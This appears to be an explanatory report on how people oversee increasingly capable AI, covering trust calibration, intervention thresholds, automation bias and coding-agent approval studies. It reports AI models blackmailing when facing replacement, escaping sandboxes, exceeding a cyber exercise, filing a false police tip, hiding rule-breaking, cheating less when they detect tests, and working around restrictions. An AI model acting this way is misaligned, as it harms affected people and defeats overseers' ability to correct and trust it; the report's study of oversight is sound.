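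*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) uses a common definition of calibrated trust, in which people judge a system to be as trustworthy as it actually is. By that standard, thinking badly of an AI is not in itself a bias. Someone who thinks an agent has a 10% chance of deleting the wrong files is too suspicious if the true chance is 1%, and too trusting if it is 30%.

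Most of the experiments described so far can't show whether participants were biased, because they compare people's ratings with other ratings rather than with the truth. OmegaAI, for example, is fictional, so there is no fact about how moral it was. Coins is an exception. Its selfish agents were indifferent, so the players who called them hostile were wrong.

### Does intelligence bring good goals?

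The orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in a 2012 paper, is the view that skill at reaching goals could in principle go with almost any final goal. If a programmer reverses the sign of the score that a chess program maximises, the same search that found the best moves will find the worst ones. Similarly, McKee and colleagues made the Coins agents selfish or prosocial by changing a single angle in the formula the agents learned from.

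The thesis is about what is possible, not what is likely, so it gives an overseer no reason to think that a skilled AI is hostile. It does give an overseer a reason not to treat the AI's skill as a sign of good will.

Instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would find many of the same intermediate steps useful, gives more reason for concern. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out an early form of it in 2008. An agent that wants to cure a disease and one that wants to win at poker can both do more with extra money and computing power, and both will fail if someone switches them off. Either might therefore resist its overseer without wishing her harm. The concern grows with skill, since a more capable agent would notice more of these steps and carry them out better.

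How far this applies to a particular system is an empirical question. An assistant that only has to summarise one document gains little from controlling more computers. An agent whose main goal is to do what its user wants also has a reason to let the user switch it off.

Some philosophers, many of them following Kant, think that reason by itself can motivate an agent to act morally. On this view, an agent that fully understands why an act is wrong has a reason not to do it, whatever it wants, and a fully rational agent would act on that reason. A machine that became rational enough would then come to care about people. Followers of Hume reply that reasoning only helps an agent get what it wants, and that its wants come from somewhere else. Clever people who do cruel things seem to support Hume, but a Kantian can answer that such people reason badly about what to do, however well they reason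 about other subjects.

Even if the Kantians are right, the orthogonality thesis may still hold, because a system could be very good at reaching goals without being rational in this fuller sense. The main question is whether training that makes a model better at coding or science also gives it the kind of understanding that moves an agent to act well. Myers and Everett call the inference from a machine's intelligence to its morality an apparent misconception. A Kantian might call it premature, but an overseer who has to decide today can't rely on the inference either way.

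### Good conduct owes much to training

The recent history of Anthropic's models suggests that their conduct depends heavily on how the company trains them. In 2025 tests set in a simulated company, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail and other misconduct in as many as 96% of scenarios, according to The Jerusalem Post. It was most likely to do so when it faced replacement or a conflict between its goals. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic traces this behaviour to internet text portraying AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, and that the company says its newer models no longer behave this way.

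The newer models are more intelligent than Opus 4, but Anthropic has also worked directly on their conduct. Anthropic's page *Alignment* describes a research team that develops methods, environments and datasets for training Claude to be helpful, harmless and honest. Someone who knew only the models' test scores and conduct might conclude that intelligence had improved their morals.

A user who expects the newest model to behave best because it is the most skilled may be right for the wrong reason. Skill and good conduct can rise together because the same company works on both, but that pattern would break if a developer pursued skill and neglected conduct. The halo effect is therefore risky even where it has so far led people to correct conclusions.

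### How models have behaved recently

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes cases in which Claude models acted in unintended ways on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than incidents it had disclosed in July and September. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company classes most of the cases as "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping.

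A more serious case arose in July 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model Claude Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models were off.

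An overseer can't simply use the rate from AISI's exercise, 9 in 43 or 21%, as the chance that her own assistant will misbehave. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 11% and 35%, and the exercise involved attacking computer networks, which her assistant probably isn't doing. In its account of Mythos 5.1, a later model, Anthropic reports finding certain kinds of misbehaviour in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. The two figures count different behaviours in different units, so their ratio means little. Still, an overseer who applied AISI's rate to routine office work would be far too suspicious, and one who applied Anthropic's to a cyberattack exercise would be far too relaxed.

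Newer models need not behave worse than older ones. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers tests in which Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain a program. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 was no more likely than Opus 5.5 to break out in these tests, although it was better at finding software flaws. It rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off.

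A newer model can improve in one respect and get worse in another, though. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often went along with instructions to assert things it knew to be false. A higher version number is therefore not a reason to suspect or trust a model.

### Models that suspect a test

Good behaviour in tests has become weaker evidence because models now often suspect they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) discusses figures that Anthropic obtained by examining its models' internal states during audits. In 43% of transcripts, Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much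 this changed the models' behaviour, or in which direction.

Another blogger, peralice (2026), estimated the size of such an effect for Claude Fable 5.2, which shares an underlying model with Mythos 5.2, in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. On a task designed to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and the comparison covers only one task. If the result holds more widely, a model could look much more honest than it is on tests it recognises.

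Tests can also make models look worse. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles better in real use than in comparable safety tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose raised its success rate a lot if the stated purpose was correct and lowered it a lot if it was wrong. Models that often guessed a test's purpose wrongly had the largest gaps between test and real use.

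This raises the question of whether to excuse a model that misbehaves because it thinks nothing is real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied replicas of the AISI exercise and argue against excusing it. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

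So an overseer should probably take bad conduct in a test seriously as a sign of what a model might do, without assuming that it will happen as often in her own work. Good conduct in a test deserves less weight than it used to because, as in the earlier Bayesian example, a harmless act is less reassuring if the agent may know that someone is watching. Records of real use help make up for this. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring during training and deployment, in addition to fixed tests and adversarial audits.

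### When is it right to stop an AI?

Even a perfectly calibrated overseer has to decide how much risk to accept. Suppose she thinks an agent's next action will do harm with probability *p*. The loss is *C* if she stops a harmless action and *L* if she lets a harmful one through. For simplicity, assume that stopping a harmful action causes no loss.

Letting the agent proceed has an expected cost of *pL*, and stopping it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. She should therefore intervene when:

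*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If a missed harm is nine times as bad as a needless stop, an overseer should stop any action with more than a 1 / (1 + 9) = 10% chance of doing harm. Most of the actions she stops near that threshold will turn out to have been harmless, but that isn't a sign of poor judgment, because missing a harm is so much worse.

Misjudged intent can now enter as a distortion of *p*. Suppose that suspicion multiplies an overseer's odds of harm by five, and that a halo effect divides them by five. (The odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), so a probability of 0.20 is odds of 0.25.)

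| Distortion | True chance of harm | Chance she perceives | What she does | Expected cost of proceeding | Expected cost of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | 0.04 | 0.17 | Stops the agent | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| Halo | 0.20 | 0.05 | Lets it proceed | 1.80 | 0.80 |

The suspicious overseer stops the agent needlessly and loses 0.60 units more, on average, than if she had let it proceed. The overseer under the halo effect allows an action she should have stopped and loses 1.00 unit more, on average, than if she had stopped it.

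Each distortion matters only when it moves *p* across the threshold. With these losses, fivefold suspicion changes the decision only if the true probability lies between about 0.02 and 0.10. Below that range the overseer still lets the agent proceed, and above it she would be right to stop it even without the suspicion. The fivefold halo changes the decision only between 0.10 and about 0.36. An overseer can therefore hold quite unfair views of an AI for years and still oversee it well if its actions are either clearly safe or clearly dangerous.

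Which distortion does more damage overall depends on the mix of actions. Suppose that of 1,000 actions, 900 have a 1% chance of doing harm, 80 have a 4% chance and 20 have a 20% chance. Suspicion wrongly stops the 80 actions with a 4% chance, each adding 0.60 units of loss, for a total of 48. The halo lets through the 20 riskiest actions, each adding 1.00 unit, for a total of 20. Each error under the halo is worse, but suspicion does more damage here because there are more borderline safe actions than risky ones. In a workplace with enough high-risk actions, the halo would do more damage.

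Fivefold distortions are plausible. In peralice's experiment, the odds that Fable 5.2 would cheat were almost seven times as high without the line about testing as with it. An overseer who based her estimate only on the runs with that line would underestimate the odds of cheating in the other runs by that factor, even if no halo effect influenced her.

What people report on a questionnaire may also differ from the *p* they act on. Spillner and colleagues had 300 people use an AI's predictions to judge whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants' stated trust in the AI correlated only weakly with how much they relied on it. Low trust ratings therefore don't establish that an overseer will stop an AI too often.

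### Why a safer AI may need more stopping

Greater skill can change *L* as well as *p*. *Overview*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for the earlier model Claude Mythos Preview, reports the card's argument that even rare misbehaviour has more severe consequences in a more capable model. For example, Mythos Preview succeeded at 84% of a set of tasks that involved exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser, compared with 15.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. If both models misused that skill equally often, Mythos Preview would do more harm. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that the potential harm grows with an agent's access and the stakes of its task.

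Suppose an upgrade cuts an agent's chance of doing harm from 0.08 to 0.02. Because the new version is more capable and handles more important work, a missed harm now causes a loss of 99 units instead of 9, while a needless stop still causes a loss of 1.

| | Chance of harm | Loss from a missed harm | Threshold for stopping | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the upgrade | 0.08 | 9 | 0.10 | Let it proceed |
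| After the upgrade | 0.02 | 99 | 0.01 | Stop it |

The upgraded agent fails a quarter as often, but the expected loss from letting it act rises from 0.72 to 1.98 units. An overseer who used to let the agent proceed should now stop it, even without assuming that it wishes anyone harm.

This overseer trusts the new version to do the right thing more often, yet she stops it more, so an experimenter might easily misread her. If researchers found that people intervene more with more capable systems, they would have to hold the stakes constant before concluding that competence had eroded perceived benevolence, or that anyone had made a mistake.

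However, the result is sensitive to the loss from a needless stop, which may also grow as an AI becomes more useful, for instance if the stop interrupts a long job that the agent would have finished correctly. In this example, letting the upgraded agent proceed becomes the better choice again once that loss reaches just over 2 units. Greater capability therefore favours more intervention only when it raises the potential loss from a failure enough to outweigh both the lower failure rate and the value of the work lost by stopping.

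### Readier to intervene or better at judging?

So far the overseer has known only how risky each kind of action is. In practice she also sees evidence about the particular action, such as an odd file path or a strange explanation. In the signal detection approach described earlier, her sensitivity is her ability to tell good actions from bad ones, and her criterion is how much evidence she needs before she steps in.

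Researchers estimate both from her hit rate (the share of bad actions she stops) and her false-alarm rate (the share of good actions she stops):

sensitivity *d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

criterion *c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A lower *c* means she intervenes on less evidence.

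Suppose that an overseer hears that her agent is cunning, and her rates change as follows.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| After the warning | 0.90 | 0.34 | 1.69 | −0.43 |

The warning has hardly changed the overseer's sensitivity, meaning her ability to tell bad actions from good ones. She now misses half as many bad actions because she stops more actions of every kind. If she looked only at her hit rate, she might think the warning had made her more perceptive.

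Whether the shift helps depends on the system she oversees. If the agent is like the one before the upgrade, with 8% of actions harmful and a loss of 9 for each miss, she loses 328 units over 1,000 actions with her old criterion and 385 with her new one, so the warning has made her oversight worse. If the agent is like the upgraded one, with 2% of actions harmful and a loss of 99 for each miss, the same shift reduces her loss from 592 units to 531. Suspicion could therefore move an overseer to a better criterion even if her reason for being suspicious is false.

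Improving her sensitivity would help more. If she reached a hit rate of 0.90 while keeping her false-alarm rate at 0.20, overseeing the upgraded agent would cost 394 units. That would require a sensitivity of about 2.1, which she could not reach just by thinking worse of the agent's motives. She would need better information about what it was doing or more skill at interpreting that information.

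Sensitivity could fall as AI improves. AISI warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as the technology develops. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that models' invalid justifications for their actions could make monitoring harder. If an overseer can no longer follow an agent's reasoning, good and bad actions look more alike, and she will wrongly suspect more good actions or miss more bad ones, whatever criterion she chooses.

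### Watching for malice and missing mistakes

An overseer who intervenes at a sensible overall rate can still look for the wrong problems. If she expects a skilled AI to be hostile, she may watch for secrecy, manipulation and odd goals, and pay less attention to whether it has misread an instruction.

The false police tip that Fortune describes could easily pass such an inspection. In July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, it submitted a form falsely claiming to have seen someone near the scene. The site marked the tip as spam, and police never acted on it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its instructions banned several other actions but "did not rule out form submissions".

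The model probably lied to the police because it treated the form as another exercise and wrote the sort of text such forms usually receive, though the same lie would look sinister coming from a person. Someone could have prevented the incident by asking whether a real person would read the form. Looking for a plot would not have helped, because they would have found none.

Some of the more serious incidents also involved harm without any sign that the model had an aim separate from its task. In a September 2026 assessment of several cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that its models' actions were misaligned. It also found that the models kept to the exercises they had been given, in some cases tried to stop the task, and never tried to hide what they had done. In its account of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the rare misbehaviour it detected was also aimed at completing the user's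 task. However, Anthropic has an interest in describing its products this way, and monitoring can miss an agent that conceals its aims well.

Suspicion of a model's motives is sometimes warranted. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog describe test cases in which models acted on their own motives against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model or steering a human co-worker. According to *Overview*, early versions of Mythos Preview broke rules then covered it up, and an analysis of their internal states found signs of deliberate concealment. An overseer who checked only for honest errors could miss such conduct.

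How an overseer should divide her attention depends on how common each problem is and how much damage it does. Suppose a missed mistake does 9 units of damage and a missed act of sabotage does 99. An overseer who watches for malice catches 80% of the sabotage but only 30% of the mistakes, while one who checks the work against its instructions catches 40% of the sabotage and 80% of the mistakes. If 5 of every 100 harmful actions are sabotage, watching for malice lets through about 698 units of damage, and checking the work lets through 468. Watching for malice is better only if sabotage makes up more than about a tenth of the harmful actions.

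## Do people overseeing more capable AI intervene too much or too little?

Overseers intervene both too much and too little, but letting wrong outputs through is better documented than overriding correct ones. Doctors often accept a machine's wrong reading, and people supervising a coding agent approve most of the dangerous commands they see. Overriding correct outputs becomes the bigger risk when the AI is much more accurate than the person checking it. No study described here shows that beliefs about an AI's intentions cause either error. There is more evidence for workload, habit and pressure from managers as causes.

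### Accepting wrong outputs

Aviation researchers first described automation bias, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. In flight-simulator experiments in the 1990s, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people with an automated aid missed problems it failed to flag and followed its wrong instructions when other instruments contradicted it. An overseer who makes either error intervenes too little.

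*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies from the past decade, with 19,774 participants in all. Two of the studies show how much a wrong suggestion can lower a specialist's accuracy, one with 30 physicians interpreting electrocardiograms (ECGs) and the other with 27 radiologists reading mammograms.

| Readers | Accuracy otherwise | Accuracy when the suggestion was wrong |
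|---|---|---|
| Cardiology fellows, ECGs | 85% | 42% |
| Other physicians, ECGs | 86% | 27% |
| Inexperienced radiologists | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of these cases right. The mammogram figures probably overstate the problem in ordinary practice, where few hospitals would keep a tool that erred as often as the AI in this study. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the researchers simulated the AI and made its first ten suggestions correct to establish its credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

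Training does not seem to prevent the error. In a trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictional patients. They could consult ChatGPT (running GPT-4o, now an old model), and about 70% did. One group got error-free answers, and the other got answers in which the researchers had planted serious mistakes. The newsletter AI-Rx reports that the first group scored 84.9% on average and the second about 14 points less.

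People can also follow an AI's mistake even when their own judgment is correct. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists assessed breast images alongside AI risk estimates, some of which were wrong. In 19.4% of the cases where trainees classified the image correctly despite a wrong estimate, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI, an error that their classifications alone would not show.

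People can trust an AI too much without having a view about its motives. One earlier review that Romeo and Conti discuss found that this is more likely when the system's output is hard to check, and that greater accuracy can make the bias worse because people stop examining a system that is nearly always right. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, some radiology residents said they changed a reading after seeing the AI's because it had pointed out something they had overlooked, and some said they trusted it more than their own first judgment.

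However, Romeo and Conti describe three studies that found no sign of automation bias. In one, participants deciding whether to end teachers' contracts followed an algorithm's low scores more readily when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name. They used the algorithm to support what they already believed.

Another experiment in the review is more relevant to suspicion. In 2021, Susanne Gaube and colleagues gave physicians diagnostic advice and told them it came from either an AI or a human. Radiologists rated the advice attributed to AI as lower in quality but relied on it anyway. If people follow advice whose quality they openly doubt, they might also follow advice from an AI whose motives they doubt, though this experiment didn't test that.

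### Overriding right outputs

Evidence on the opposite error is thinner, partly because fewer researchers look for it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024), physicians scored 76% on diagnostic cases when they could use a language model and 74% when they couldn't. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so those with access gained much less than they could have. They may have rejected good answers or asked the model worse questions than the researchers did.

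Breast screening often uses two readers, and the second can overrule the first. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers who followed an AI with second readers who followed a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. For example, if second readers corrected 40% of wrong human opinions, they would correct about 57% of wrong AI opinions. Second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged.

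This is a rare case of people scrutinising an AI more than a human. They may have done so because overruling software is less awkward than overruling a colleague, rather than because they suspect machines. Despite the greater scrutiny, final accuracy was lower with an AI first reader (80.8%) than with a human one (85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms at the threshold the researchers had chosen.

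Overriding an AI is often the right decision. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested software on X-rays of children with a brittle-bone condition. Most of the radiologists contradicted the software in 86 instances and were right in 76, including 52 where the software had missed a fracture. These figures count only overrides on which most radiologists agreed, so they are weak evidence about a single overseer working alone.

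### A supervisor less accurate than the system

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a hypothetical hospital where doctors review the treatment plans of an AI called DocBot. DocBot is right in 90% of cases and the doctors in 80%. The article raises the question of how often a doctor could tell which of DocBot's plans are wrong.

Suppose each case has a yes-or-no answer, and the doctor and DocBot make their mistakes independently. DocBot is then right and the doctor wrong in 18% of cases (0.90 × 0.20), and the reverse happens in 8% (0.10 × 0.80). They disagree in 26% of cases, and the doctor is right in 31% of those (8/26). If she overrides DocBot whenever they disagree, accuracy falls from 90% to her own 80%.

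The table keeps the doctor at 80% and varies DocBot.

| DocBot's accuracy | Cases in which they disagree | Disagreements in which the doctor is right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 38% | 63% |
| 90% | 26% | 31% |
| 98% | 21% | 8% |

A doctor who trusts her own judgment improves the decisions of the weakest version of DocBot and makes those of the other two worse. Her behaviour is the same with all three, so she could start over-intervening simply because DocBot had improved, without thinking any worse of its intentions.

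She can still improve accuracy if she can tell when she is likely to be right. Suppose DocBot is 90% accurate, and she overrides it in half of the disagreements where she is right and a tenth of those where she is wrong. Accuracy rises to 92.2%. If she instead overrides it in three-tenths of the disagreements where she is wrong, accuracy falls to 88.6%. With DocBot at 98%, she would have to be more than 12 times as likely to override it in disagreements where she is right as in those where she is wrong to avoid lowering accuracy.

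Drawing partly on a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, In-Mind reports that people and AI together rarely do better than the AI alone. Where the AI exceeds human expertise, the pair may do slightly better than people alone, but human involvement tends to make the AI's decisions less accurate. The experiment by Spillner and colleagues on predicting which students would graduate fits this fairly well. Participants who made a first guess without help were right 67% of the time, while the AI and participants' final answers were each right 73% of the time.

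These results are a weaker argument against oversight than they seem, because they mostly measure average accuracy, while an overseer's main task is to prevent serious harm. As the earlier discussion of thresholds showed, an overseer may be right to accept many needless stops to avoid one disaster. For example, a doctor who lowers DocBot's average accuracy but catches its few lethal prescriptions could be well worth having.

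### What people do with coding agents

A coding agent may ask dozens of times a day for permission to run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are harmless, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them, and the high approval rate does not by itself show neglect.

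To test how well people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

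The decline within a session is good evidence of habit. People had no new reason to trust the agent's motives after the fiftieth request, but they had clicked "approve" many times without consequence. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". Testers in a practice environment had less to lose than programmers working on their own code, so real users may be more careful.

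The two figures suggest that one person can make both errors. Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous. A user who refuses 3% of 1,000 requests refuses 30, at least 29 of which are safe. Some refusals of safe commands are reasonable, since she may want the job done another way. But if she is as inattentive as the testers, she will probably approve the dangerous command. Her overall rate of intervention is therefore a very poor measure of whether she intervenes at the right moments.

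Anthropic ran the same 1,053 dangerous commands past "auto mode", an automated check that now replaces most permission requests. Auto mode blocked 937 of them. Testers caught only six of the commands it allowed, so requiring approval from both would have blocked 943, about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone. This comparison supported Anthropic's decision to make auto mode the default from August 2026. It shows that people intervened too little, but not whether they or auto mode had better judgment overall, because it leaves out how often each blocked something harmless.

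People are more passive about some things than others. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A plan concerns what users want done, which they know better than the agent does, whereas a single command may be hard to interpret and looks much like the last one.

### Neglect, or another way of supervising?

Experienced users give Claude Code more freedom and also interrupt it more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses use of the agent between late 2025 and early 2026, before the current models existed. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Meanwhile, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% among those with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent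 starting and stopping.)

Anthropic interprets this as a change in strategy. New users approve each step in advance, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder instead stresses that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions are fair, since the rate nearly doubled but rose by only four percentage points.

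The interruption figures are also per turn, which could mislead if experienced users' turns last longer. For example, if a newcomer's turns lasted one minute and an experienced user's lasted three, interrupting 5% and 9% of turns would mean one interruption every 20 minutes of agent work for the newcomer and one every 33 minutes for the experienced user.

Even so, experienced users seem more likely to have changed how they supervise than to have stopped paying attention. The dangerous-command test suggests that approving each step is a weak safeguard, so they may lose little protection by giving it up. They also interrupt more often, while inattentive users would interrupt less. A separate Anthropic analysis found that people who knew more about the subject of their task let Claude do more work per instruction and succeeded more often. This is consistent with sensible delegation, although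 experts might succeed more often however they supervised.

The new style has its own drawbacks. Interrupting an agent works only if the user notices the problem before it does damage, and it can't undo a message already sent to a customer. Mistakes are easier to catch in time in software than in most work, because programmers can test code before releasing it. The data also can't show whether people interrupted at the right moments.

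Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by the user's reason. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Others had enough help already, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Suspicion of the agent's motives isn't among the listed reasons, but the list covers only about two-thirds of interruptions, and a suspicious user might stop the agent without saying why.

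Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If greater competence made these users suspicious, it led to too few extra interventions to offset the reduced need for help.

It is harder to say whether they were still intervening often enough, because Anthropic's summary gives the doubling in the success rate but not the rates before and after. If we assume for simplicity that the success rate applied to all their work, a rise from 30% to 60% would mean 43% fewer failures, roughly matching the 39% drop in interventions. A rise from 10% to 20% would mean only 11% fewer failures, and people would have been letting many more of them pass.

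Users' willingness to let the agent work doesn't seem to follow capability closely either. Turns at the 99.9th percentile of length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months, without jumping when Anthropic released a new model. People appear to have gradually given the agent more freedom as they got used to it, and they probably also set it longer tasks.

### What the law assumes

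Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the version published by the European Commission, overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly and detect anomalies. These requirements are hardest to meet for the most capable systems. In the DocBot example, the overseer would have to recognise errors that DocBot itself could not avoid.

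The rules do not apply to listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, until December 2027. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, lawmakers postponed them partly because the technical standards were late, and most of those standards are still in development.

Under the article, overseers should "remain aware" of automation bias, but the trial with AI-trained physicians suggests that awareness may not be enough. Romeo and Conti describe a more encouraging study of personnel selection, in which people who had been warned about possible AI errors checked the AI's recommendations more thoroughly. Emphasising people's responsibility for the decision had no significant effect.

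Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some uses in policing and border control. Two inattentive reviewers can still miss most errors. If each independently caught 13.6% of them, like the testers in Anthropic's study, together they would catch about 25%.

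The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, has challenged the optimism behind such rules. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) uses cases from several countries to illustrate twelve mistaken assumptions, including that overseers know what to do, have the authority to do it and want to protect the people affected.

Two of those cases show how an employer can suppress intervention. In Poland, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could formally override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, an automated system compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices. Staff were supposed to review the notices, but many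 let them through without checking them properly because managers rewarded volume over accuracy.

Fear of blame can have the same effect. The EDPS points out that an operator may hesitate to override a system in case its recommendation turns out to be correct. She would then have to explain a mistake that was hers alone, whereas she could share the blame with the software if she followed a wrong recommendation.

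The EDPS also describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre of 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Their employer's wishes would probably have explained their decisions better than their beliefs about the AI's intentions.

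### No test of the whole chain

No single study cited here varies an AI's capability, measures how benevolent people think it is, and records whether they stop it, so the link from perceived benevolence to wrong interventions is an inference.

The third Coins study comes closest to measuring intervention, because it also recorded whether people chose to keep playing with the agent. But leaving a game partner isn't the same as overruling an agent that is doing a job, and the game had no correct choice, so errors couldn't be counted. In the experiment with runners and bankers, the bankers could lend less but couldn't intervene.

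Research on trust suggests that the link could be weak. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, reported trust correlated at 0.25 with how often people accepted the AI's suggestions. If that relationship were entirely causal, a one-standard-deviation fall in trust would lower a person's acceptance rate by about three percentage points, or roughly one suggestion in 32. Other studies find a stronger link. In a dermatology experiment that Romeo and Conti review, trust accounted for up to 24% of the variation in reliance, compared with about 6% in Spillner and colleagues' data.

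Neither figure measures benevolence alone. Spillner and colleagues' questionnaire included sections on the AI's reliability and technical competence, so a participant could have rated the AI highly while being unsure whose interests it served. That doubt might matter little to someone predicting which students will graduate, but much more to someone deciding whether an agent may keep working overnight.

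## What helps people judge an AI's ability and its intentions separately?

No study described here shows that any remedy makes overseers better at judging an AI's intentions. Questionnaires that score ability and morality separately can reveal when people confuse the two, but they don't stop the confusion, and giving the AI a friendlier manner can make it worse. The most promising approach is to have people check what a system has done, so that they rely less on their impression of its character.

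| Remedy | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Separate scores for ability and morality | Tested as a measure, not as a way to improve oversight |
| A warmer manner | Tested: can raise trust and lower accuracy |
| Telling people how capable an AI is | Barely tested on real people |
| Explanations | Tested, with often disappointing results |
| Active checking | Tested against automation bias, not against misjudged intent |
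| Review triggers based on stakes | Proposal |
| Rules that build in distrust of overseers | Proposal |
| Test cases for reviewers | Proposal, though experimenters already plant errors |

### Separate scores

A single generic measure of trust can obscure what users are judging, as *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) points out. *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (Malle and Ullman, 2023) describes a questionnaire that scores different kinds of trust separately. Its second version has 20 short items, four for each of five qualities. Reliability and competence make up performance trust, while ethics, transparency and benevolence make up moral trust. People can also answer "Does Not Fit" to any item, so someone who thinks a program has no intentions doesn't have to give it the lowest score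 for kindness.

Suppose an upgrade makes an assistant seem one point better on each of the eight performance items and two points worse on each of the four benevolence items. The total stays the same, so a company that tracked only overall trust would conclude that nothing had changed.

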